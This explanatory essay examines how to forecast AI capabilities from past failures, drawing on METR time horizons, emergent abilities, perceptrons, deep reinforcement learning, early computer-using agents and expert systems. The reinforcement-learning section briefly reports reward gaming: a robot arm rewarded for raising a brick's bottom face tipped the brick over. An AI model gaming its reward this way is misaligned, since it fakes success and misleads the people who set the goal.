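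Other researchers found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts is about 2.3 times shorter than the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. In Zhao's model, this implies that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded from the single curve. The inference also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

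Zhao tested a version of that assumption on artificial tasks with two open models. In four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. The longer task also came with longer lists, which seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. An agent may therefore fail at a step in a long task even if it can do that step in isolation, so we can't calculate its chance of completing a long task just by multiplying its scores on the parts.

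### METR's time horizon

METR's measure does not depend on any of these theories. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and each one has instructions and a program that scores the result. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled people to do it and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

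chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. The fitted parameters are h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the same method to mathematical puzzles, calls the curve a convenient form that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down.

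People often misread a two-hour horizon. The two hours are how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR bases that time on a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can do half of everything an employee does in two hours.

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some leading models. The last two columns give calculated, not measured, success rates for each model on an eight-hour task, first under Ord's original half-life model and then under METR's curve with β set to 1.

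| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Eight-hour task, constant half-life | Eight-hour task, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | practically 0 | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | 0.1% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 9% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 33% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 63% | 60% |

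In the two years after GPT-4, agents' time horizon grew about twelvefold. Someone who tested agents only on tasks that take a full day would have missed nearly all of that growth, and would then have seen agents go from rarely succeeding to succeeding more than half the time within a year.

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months on average, but the pace was not constant. METR's original estimate, based on models from 2019 onwards, was a doubling every seven months. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the LessWrong forum, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. It attributed the faster pace partly to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and predicted a return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. In METR's latest update, from November, the doubling time is still about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and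 colleagues, 2026).

A forecaster who knew GPT-4's four-minute horizon and the seven-month doubling time could have watched AutoGPT fail and still expected agents to do day-long tasks within about four years, without assuming a breakthrough. An eight-hour task is 120 times as long as a four-minute one, or about 6.9 doublings. At seven months each, those take four years, which points to March 2027. Nobody had these numbers in April 2023, because METR did not publish the method until 2025. People argued about whether agents worked, when it would have been more useful to ask how long a task agents could do and how fast that length was growing.

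### How far to trust the horizon

The task suite that METR used until mid-2026 had few tasks at the top of its range, and none that took a person more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Leaving out the public tasks, which a model might have seen in training, cut the model's estimated horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. METR traced most of the fall to a handful of tasks from one collection, where the high scores looked genuine.

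The way the curve is fitted can also make a better agent look worse on the 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on very short tasks, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate, more often for long tasks than short ones. When METR compared estimates with measured times, four in five estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones whose length was overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction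 from zero to 60%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it averages times, which lowers the horizons. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that counting the failures raises them by 28% to 47%.

The trend is more reliable than its individual points. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If all the times are wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down without changing slope. An error that affects only the long tasks would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule that out because METR may have hired more skilled people for harder tasks.

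A deeper criticism is that doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated the relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

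This helps explain a complaint from METR's other critics. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the horizon barely separates GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Both models fall in the flat stretch. If a 4-minute task and a 15-minute task are about equally hard for an AI, a few lucky runs can move a model's horizon from one length to the other, making it very uncertain.

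Nguyen and Fithian accept that the horizons have risen exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the results, they got almost the same chart as METR. But they see no reason why still longer tasks should keep getting harder at the same rate. Above 30 hours, difficulty may level off again, in which case agents would progress quickly, or it may rise steeply, in which case they would seem to stop improving. A forecaster who extends the line from 12 hours to a month is guessing at the difficulty of tasks nobody has yet put on the chart.

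According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. It also adds some that require judgement, on which models do worse. People disagree about how well time horizons carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the extrapolations go beyond anything METR measured, the comparison casts more doubt on them than on METR's work. Still, agents will probably have much shorter horizons on office work than the chart shows.

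### Emergent abilities

Long tasks are one case of a more general problem with pass-or-fail tests. Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to it in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. In one example, several smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic such as adding three-digit numbers, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They found dozens of such cases. If abilities arrive like this, we can learn almost nothing about the next model from one model's failure.

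Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the scorer accepts it only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time passes 3% of the time. At 70% per digit it passes 17% of the time, and at 90% it passes 59% of the time. The compounding formula applies here too, with digits in place of steps, so steady improvement per digit produces a sharp rise in the score.

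"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic ability came from the way its answers were scored. When the researchers counted how many tokens were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, the jumps became smooth improvement. Testing on more problems also showed that the smaller models had low scores instead of zero. In BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two kinds of scoring. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right choice first. The researchers also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

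Defenders of emergence still have a point even if all this is true. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with four correct digits out of five, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. A smooth score also helps a forecaster only if it shows when the pass rate will rise. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that models too small to pass assigned steadily higher probabilities to the correct answers with increasing size, but they could not use this to predict the size at which a model would start to pass. A score that makes progress look smooth is also much easier to find after the ability has appeared.

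### Seeing an ability before it arrives

Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it forecast the model's success on a set of short programming problems using results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate rather than the pass rate.

The earlier 100-step task shows why logarithms help. The tester saw success rates of practically zero in the first two years, then 0.6%, 8%, 28% and 53%. The natural logarithms of the true success rates are about −22, −10.5, −5.1, −2.5, −1.3 and −0.6. These roughly halve every year, as the error rate does, so a forecaster who had the first three logarithms could have predicted the rest.

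Taking the logarithm requires at least a few successes, though. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Shengding Hu and colleagues (2023) get them by letting a small model retry a problem until it passes. They then use the number of tries to estimate a success rate that an ordinary test would record as zero. Before training a larger model, they used results from a series of small ones to predict its score on programming problems almost exactly.

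The method works only if attempts are cheap to run and answers are cheap to check. In the second year of the example, the agent succeeds at a 100-step task about once in 38,000 tries. At 2023 prices, when a full 50-step run with GPT-4 could cost $14.40, waiting for one success would have cost about a million dollars. Rare passes can also be lucky guesses, particularly when there are few possible answers, and a lucky guess isn't an early sign of skill.

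In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues took a different approach and gave models further training on a task they were still failing. These models began to pass at a smaller size than models without the extra training, and more training data lowered that size further. Snell and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how large a model would need to be to pass with no extra training. In some cases they could tell whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That warning is useful, but at the recent pace of AI it comes a year or two ahead at most.

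None of these methods has an established equivalent for tasks that take a person days. The nearest substitute is to split a long task into parts and test agents on each one, though Zhao's experiments suggest that the parts will look easier on their own than they are within the full task.

### What a zero score means

A score of zero puts an upper limit on the success rate. If an agent fails 20 out of 20 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 14%. After 100 failures out of 100, the limit is about 3%. Either result is reason enough not to rely on the agent for that task in that setup.

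The limit applies to the kind of attempt the tester made. GPT-5 always failed at some tasks and always succeeded at others of the same length, so 20 failures at one task may show only that it lacked one skill. Twenty failures at 20 different tasks are better evidence about tasks of that kind.

A score of zero doesn't show how far an agent is from success. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, observe that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, and that a test can compare models only while their scores are in the middle. If the task in the earlier example of 20 failures has 100 steps, and errors compound as in the simple formula, the agent could be getting up to 98% of steps right. It would then need to halve its error rate about one and a half times to reach an even chance of success, which would take less than six months if error rates halve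 as fast as METR's horizon doubles. An agent that gets only half its steps right would produce the same 20 failures but need about 22 months. An agent that lacks some essential ability might need much longer, since halving its other errors won't supply that ability.

The tester can tell the first two agents apart by recording how far each run gets. An agent that is 98% reliable typically completes about 34 steps before its first fatal mistake, while one that is 50% reliable usually fails on the first or second.

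## Failures that later inputs overcame: neural networks and early reinforcement learning

An agent that makes fewer mistakes every year will still fail if it lacks something essential. A forecaster then has to ask what is missing and whether anyone is likely to supply it. People looking back on old failures in AI often answer that the methods were sound and lacked only scale, because the computers of the time were too small.

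We can check this answer against three well-known failures. Interest in neural networks collapsed around 1970. In the 2010s, reinforcement learning did very well at some games but disappointed most people who tried it on anything else. In 2016 and 2017, agents that tried to learn to use a computer with a mouse and keyboard got little further than simple exercises. All three approaches later recovered, which is partly why people still discuss them. We can therefore learn from these cases what each recovery required, but not how often failed methods recover.

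### What Minsky and Papert proved

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its makers train it on examples instead of writing rules for it, and a procedure adjusts the strength, or weight, of the connections when the answer is wrong. The best-known early network was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Rosenblatt's training procedure always finds weights that give the right answer for every training example, if such weights exist.

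In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved that for some tasks no suitable weights exist, so more examples or a faster computer can't help. The usual small example is exclusive-or, where the machine should answer "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. When both inputs are off, the total is zero and the answer should be "no", so the threshold can't be below zero. When only one input is on, the answer should be "yes", so each weight must be above the threshold. But then their sum is also above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on.

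The main theorems were about larger machines, which apply a layer of fixed detectors to a picture and then add up the results. To determine whether a picture contains an odd number of black dots, such a machine needs at least one detector that covers every dot. If each detector covers only a small region, the machine can't determine whether a shape is in one piece.

A second layer of trainable units solves the exclusive-or problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third outputs "yes" if the first fires without the second. This takes only nine adjustable numbers. Researchers in 1969 knew that such networks could exist, but they had no practical way to train them because they couldn't work out how much each unit in the middle had contributed to a wrong answer.

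Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion about these deeper networks. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, they saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to networks with many layers. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and added that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about training.

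### How a proof and an opinion became one verdict

The historian of science Mikel Olazaran studied what happened to this distinction in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He describes an "official" version of events in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could make no further progress, so AI had to abandon them. Olazaran attributes this version to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols by rules. By then, symbolic AI had its own funding and authority to defend. Papert later told the story as a fairy tale in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. Two sisters, one natural and one artificial, fall out over the riches of Lord DARPA, named after the Pentagon's research agency, and Minsky and Papert play the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

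Olazaran's earlier doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), took a stronger position from the sociology of science: one side's technical superiority results from the end of a controversy, so it can't be what ended it. That seems wrong about the theorems, which are true regardless of who controls the grants. It fits the opinion about deeper networks much better, because there was no proof to settle that question.

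Olazaran also observes that once a controversy closes, the losing side finds it harder and harder to make its case plausible. We can therefore learn less from the years that follow. Few people had the money or encouragement to work on neural networks between 1969 and 1980, so there were far fewer real attempts than the length of that period suggests. The earlier verdict had helped to cause the lack of success that a sceptic in 1980 could have cited against neural networks.

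The missing training method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation. They replaced the perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change to any weight slightly changes the output. The method works back through the layers from the output, using calculus to find how much each weight contributes to the error, and then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A computer of 1969 could have trained a network with nine weights this way.

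Scale mattered more afterwards. In a LessWrong discussion, *The perceptron controversy*, one commenter argues that useful neural networks would have been unaffordable twenty years earlier. Such networks need many circuits working in parallel, while early computers saved money by reusing one small circuit. This is plausible for a task like recognising photographs. AlexNet, which won most of the field over to neural networks in 2012, learned from more than a million labelled images on two graphics processors. A shortage of computation therefore explains much of the wait between 1986 and 2012, but not why nobody could train a second layer in 1969.

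O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls Minsky and Papert's "sterile" remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The remark was wrong, but Minsky and Papert labelled it as intuition and invited others to test it. The people who treated it as a theorem made a worse mistake.

### Eighty-three hours to learn an Atari game

Deep reinforcement learning uses reward to train a neural network that chooses an agent's actions. By 2015 the company DeepMind had used it to train agents to play Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players.

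Alex Irpan, who worked on robots at Google, thought these successes gave outsiders the wrong idea. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), he wrote that whenever people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he said no, and that he expected to be right at least 70% of the time.

His first complaint was how much practice the agents needed. The best agent of the time took about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match human scores on a typical Atari game, which most people pick up within minutes. The previous record was 70 million frames, and DeepMind's 2015 agent had not matched human scores after 200 million. Simulated figures needed about 6,400 hours of processor time to learn to run an obstacle course.

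The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* explains the slowness by comparing the agent to a person who has never played any game. This person sits down to a board game knowing which moves are legal, but not what they mean or what counts as winning. They slowly work out some patterns from their losses, but need many thousands of games to win even narrowly. Human players of Atari games, by contrast, already know that ladders are for climbing and that falling into a pit is usually bad.

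Training was also unreliable. Irpan ran the same program ten times on one of the simplest tasks, balancing a pendulum, and changed only the random starting point. Three of the runs failed. Even when training worked, agents often learned the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack Lego bricks rewarded it for raising the bottom face of a red brick, and the arm learned to tip the brick over. Other agents played laser tag well against the opponent they had trained with, but badly against an equally trained opponent from another run.

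Irpan's conclusion was narrower than this list might suggest. He noted that deep reinforcement learning did well when practice was almost unlimited, the reward was clear and frequent, and the agent could play against itself. Go meets these conditions, but most useful work doesn't. He was sceptical that better hardware would fix everything, and listed nine possible futures for the method. In one, researchers would first train a network some other way and use reinforcement learning only to improve it. DeepMind had done this with the first AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games. Other futures relied on knowledge carried over from earlier tasks, or on rewards learned from human ratings. In 2018, Irpan still told people that reinforcement learning wouldn't solve their problem, but he also told them to ask again in a few years.

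Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that large advances in algorithms had already dealt with most of these problems. Agents needed less practice, could learn from records of past behaviour, and could take human preferences as their reward. Tessler's examples show that several failures had causes other than a shortage of computation. But better algorithms were not what made reinforcement learning widely useful. By 2024, people who used it to train chatbots were telling Irpan that almost any reinforcement learning algorithm gave acceptable results if the human preference data were good.

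### Irpan's revisions

Irpan has also published forecasts of when AI will match people at almost all economically valuable work, with a rough guess at how much of the progress comes from computation and how much from new ideas. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) compared his views with those of 2015, and Irpan (2024) revised them again.

| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Share of progress from computation |
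|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 65% |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 | 80% |

Between the first and second rows he wrote one of the most thorough catalogues of failure in the field, but his forecast moved to an earlier date. He stood by his account of the failures but thought he had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Researchers see how hard it is to get something working with today's tools and assume it will stay that hard, but the tools improve too, and their improvements multiply. If ten parts of the research process each get 1.26 times better, the whole process gets ten times better. Networks had also begun to learn far more from unlabelled data, so human labour no longer imposed the limit he had expected.

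In the same essay he made the mistake again, on a smaller scale. GPT-3 had impressed him, but because it only predicted text, he guessed that changing its training to give it intentions or agency would be "much, much more difficult than it sounds". In 2024 he reported that it had turned out fairly easy. Developers kept the same training objective and gave the model examples of instructions with good responses. A model trained this way did better than an untuned one more than a hundred times its size.

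Irpan took this as evidence for the importance of scale, because so few new ideas had been necessary. It could equally be evidence for the importance of ideas, because one idea that took few resources had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in size. His percentages don't show which reading is right, and he admitted that the years in his forecasts came from gut feeling. The direction of his revisions is more informative than the numbers. Irpan knew the failures of 2018 in detail, and between 2015 and 2024 he moved the early part of his forecast 17 years earlier, for reasons that had little to do with reinforcement learning itself.

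### Clicking at random

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs for training agents. The agent saw the screen's pixels, sent mouse movements and key presses, and received a reward when it did well. World of Bits, which Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues published in 2017, applied the same idea to tasks on web pages. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted agents that could do office work, and didn't see how mastering games would lead to them.

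Irpan had hoped for a collection of tasks varied enough to teach agents general skills. He wrote in 2018 that Universe was an attempt at one, but from what he had heard, it was too difficult, so "not much got done".

Suppose that filling in a form takes five clicks in the right order, and that the right target for each click covers a hundredth of the screen. An agent that clicks at random will complete the form, on average, once in ten billion attempts (100 × 100 × 100 × 100 × 100). At one attempt per second, its first reward would take more than 300 years on average. Until then it learns nothing, because reinforcement learning works by comparing actions that led to more reward with actions that led to less, and every attempt so far has scored zero.

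More computation hardly helps, because each further click multiplies the number of attempts needed by a hundred. An agent with ten thousand times as much computation can learn forms only two clicks longer. A designer could give a partial reward for each correct click, but would have to work out the correct clicks for every form in advance.

World of Bits used demonstrations instead. People recorded themselves doing the tasks, and the agents learned to imitate the recordings before training further with reinforcement learning. The agents could then do a range of simple web tasks, but they learned little about websites that were not in the recordings.

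In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview published by Patel, Karpathy said the work had come "so early that we shouldn't have been working on that". An agent that pressed keys and clicked at random would use enormous amounts of computation without making progress. It needed a network that already represented the world well, and Karpathy thinks this had to come from a language model. He says that with Atari and Universe, researchers tried to build complete agents too soon.

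This judgment is made with hindsight, but some independent evidence supports it. In 2023 Geunwoo Kim, Pierre Baldi and Stephen McAleer tested agents built on language models on an expanded set of the World of Bits exercises. With a handful of demonstrations per task, these agents outperformed others that had learned from tens of thousands. The exercises had not become easier, and the new agents needed no reward designed for each task.

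Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, concludes that abilities tend to arrive quickly once the groundwork exists, and wonders whether it is better to wait when something is extremely hard. Waiting works only if someone else lays the groundwork, and in 2017 few people thought of predicting text as groundwork for using a mouse. The early attempts also produced the exercises later used to measure progress.

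### What pretraining supplied

Pretraining taught agents most of what they could not learn by clicking at random. To predict the next word of a help page, a model has to learn that people fill in a form before they submit it, and that the "Cancel" button loses their work. To predict the next line of a program, it has to keep track of what the earlier lines did. The internet contains a huge number of such examples, and nobody has to design a reward for them, because each prediction can be checked against the actual next word. Developers later trained the models on images too, which let them read a screen.

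Karpathy distinguishes two things a model gains from pretraining: knowledge, and general skills such as noticing a pattern in its prompt and continuing it. He compares pretraining to a crude form of evolution. A zebra can run within minutes of its birth because evolution has already supplied most of what running requires, and on his account pretraining similarly brings a network to the point where reinforcement learning becomes possible. Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, and he suspects that models rely too much on what they remember and would be better agents if they remembered less.

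Further training on instructions then makes the model try to do what the user asks. Suppose it now picks the right target with each click half the time. It will complete the five-click form once in 32 attempts, so it will get its first reward within a minute instead of after three centuries. Reinforcement learning can then use these rewards to improve the model. If training raises the success rate of each click to 90%, the agent will complete 59% of forms.

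### How reward teaches an agent to recover

A model that only imitates people is particularly weak on long tasks. Its examples mostly show competent people doing things correctly, so they include few of the situations that its own mistakes create. Once it has opened the wrong menu, for example, it is in an unfamiliar situation and more likely to make another mistake.

If an agent imitating an expert has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first error, and in the worst case gets every later step wrong, it will get 37 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task. An agent that imitates the expert equally well but can return to familiar ground immediately after each error will get only one step wrong on average.

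Reinforcement learning addresses this because the agent practises in situations it has created itself. In a common version, the agent attempts the same task many times and a program checks the final results. Training then makes the actions in the better runs more likely and those in the worse runs less likely. Suppose the agent opens the wrong menu in several runs. In some of these it notices, closes the menu and finishes the task, while in others it carries on and fails. The successful runs get the reward, so the agent becomes more likely to notice the mistake and close the menu. Nobody has to demonstrate the correction or know beforehand which mistakes the agent will make.

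This works only if the agent already recovers occasionally, since a correction that never occurs can't earn a reward. Pretraining helps here too, because the internet contains many discussions of what to do when a program shows an error message.

Sinha and colleagues' experiment on compounding errors fits this account, since models trained to reason before answering coped with planted mistakes that made other models do worse. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though, because the models differ in other ways.

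Agents that use a screen have improved very quickly on this foundation. OSWorld tests them on 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. When researchers introduced it in April 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. On a corrected version of the test, Anthropic reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Agents now routinely complete the kind of computer task that Universe's agents could not begin to learn. However, a human-level score doesn't show that an agent can do an office worker's computer tasks for a whole day, because the test's tasks are short and an agent can do some of them by writing a script instead of clicking.

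Karpathy was slow to expect this. In the October 2025 interview he said that agents couldn't yet use computers and that making them work like an employee would take about a decade, although he already used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive. Fortune (2025) quoted his summary: "Overall, the models are not there." Five months later, Ma (2026) reported him saying that he hadn't written a line of code in months. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since programming is only part of what an employee does. But they suggest that someone can explain very well why an earlier attempt came too soon and still be unsure whether the present one has too.

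### Sutton, Brooks and the claim that AI only needed scale

People who say that AI only needed scale often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He says researchers keep building in what they know because it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a much larger scale. In chess, for example, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton gives similar accounts of Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

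The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity was still needed, but in different places. In image recognition, people designed networks whose first layers treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture, so the networks didn't need extensive training to learn this. Other people assembled and labelled the training images. Brooks considered it sleight of hand to ignore all this work.

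They disagree about the facts less than their titles suggest. Sutton's essay mentions the same design, called convolution, among the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. He also writes that hand-built knowledge lost because computation became cheap "and a means was found to put it to good use". People who quote him for the claim that only scale was missing leave out that second cause.

For perceptrons the claim is false. The simple perceptron could not have learned exclusive-or on any computer. It needed a second layer and a method for training it. The claim is roughly true of the 25 years after that method appeared, when much larger networks and data sets made an approach that already worked useful. Later results also supported Sutton's preference for learning over built-in rules, since neural networks eventually outperformed the rules of symbolic AI in vision and speech.

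Reinforcement learning in games provides the strongest case for scale. Where a computer can simulate a game faster than real time and check who won, more computation produces more practice and better play. Irpan cites MuZero, a DeepMind program that used 16 specialised processors to train its network for each board game and 1,000 to play the games it learned from. But he also recalls that self-play "sputtered and died" without such conditions, whatever the amount of computation. Even within games, new ideas also contributed to progress, as the fall from 70 million frames to 18 million shows. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study that partly supports Sutton, in which general techniques for stabilising neural network training helped more than improvements specific to reinforcement learning.

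Agents that use a screen needed scale, but people first had to apply it to a different problem, predicting text. Increasing the computation spent on that problem roughly ten thousand times gave agents most of the knowledge they lacked, whereas a similar increase in random clicking would have achieved almost nothing. This outcome fits Sutton's general rule, since predicting text is also learning at scale. It fits Brooks's reply too, because the knowledge came from the billions of pages that people had written.

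According to Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, a summary of his interview with Patel, Sutton suspects that language models are one more example of systems full of human knowledge that methods learning from experience will overtake, and he does not claim them as a victory. The growing use of reinforcement learning after pretraining is a partial move toward such methods, though so far it has had to start from models trained on human text.

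Brooks's predictions about cost were less accurate. He expected slowing hardware progress and rising power use to make ever larger training runs impractical, but companies kept paying for them. He was right that individuals and most universities would no longer be able to afford the work, which is why the hobbyists who built AutoGPT could change only the scaffold.

Neither essay gives a forecaster a way to tell which failed method will recover. One reply to Sutton, quoted in Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning*, describes AI research as trying many things and discarding the 99% that fail, and argues that the remaining 1% matter as much as the computation. Most of the discarded methods did not start working when given more computation. Someone watching the agents of 2017 could have worked out that random clicking would almost never earn a reward, that more computers wouldn't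 change this, and that an easily obtained source of knowledge about what buttons do would. They could not have told from this whether such a source was coming, and the people best placed to judge that were training networks to predict text.

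## Early successes that misled: expert systems and self-driving cars

While few people worked on neural networks, symbolic AI prospered. In the 1970s researchers built a rule-following program that chose antibiotics about as well as specialists did, and by the mid-1980s another such program was saving a large computer maker millions of dollars a year. Many people concluded that machines would soon take over expert work in general. They read too much into these successes, as others later did with AutoGPT's failure.

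### Programs made of rules

An expert system consists of a list of if-then rules, which engineers write down after long interviews with an expert, and a program called an inference engine, which links the rules into chains. Suppose a small medical system has three rules:

- If the patient has reddish spots, the patient has a rash.
- If the patient has a rash and has never had a measles vaccination, the patient probably has measles.
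- If the patient probably has measles, isolate the patient.

When a doctor asks whether to isolate a patient, the engine searches for a rule that recommends isolation. That rule requires measles, the measles rule requires a rash and a missing vaccination, and the rash rule requires spots. No rule can establish whether the patient has spots or has been vaccinated, so the engine prompts the doctor for both facts. If the doctor reports spots and no vaccination, the engine infers a rash, then measles, and recommends isolation. It can also show the doctor every rule it used.

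MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal in this way, using several hundred rules. Researchers at Stanford University developed it in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN and eight people each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries: five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

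The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions also always covered the microbe that turned out to be responsible. This was a much better test than anybody gave AutoGPT in its first weeks, but it was small. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member received 50, which supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as a specialist, but not that it was better. The test also covered only one part of a doctor's job, because somebody else had already examined the patients and decided which facts belonged in the summaries.

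The first great commercial success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers ordered their computers part by part, and some orders included incompatible parts or lacked necessary ones. Technical editors checked every order by hand, and several attempts to automate the work had failed. XCON began with about 750 rules in 1980 and soon handled most orders. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. It also reports that for several years XCON was the only commercial expert system by which other companies could judge the technology's value.

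So a whole industry was drawing conclusions from a single case. Suppose that, before hearing of XCON, an investor in 1984 saw a 10% chance that expert systems would take over most expert work within ten years. If that was going to happen, a success like XCON was almost certain to have appeared by 1984, say with a probability of 0.95. But if expert systems suited only narrow, well-defined jobs, one would probably still have succeeded at the job McDermott picked, say with a probability of 0.6, because he picked it for looking suitable. XCON's success should then have raised the investor's estimate from 10% to 15%.

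### Outside the rules

Given a ten-year-old car that has reddish spots and has never been vaccinated, a system using the measles rules recommends isolating the car.

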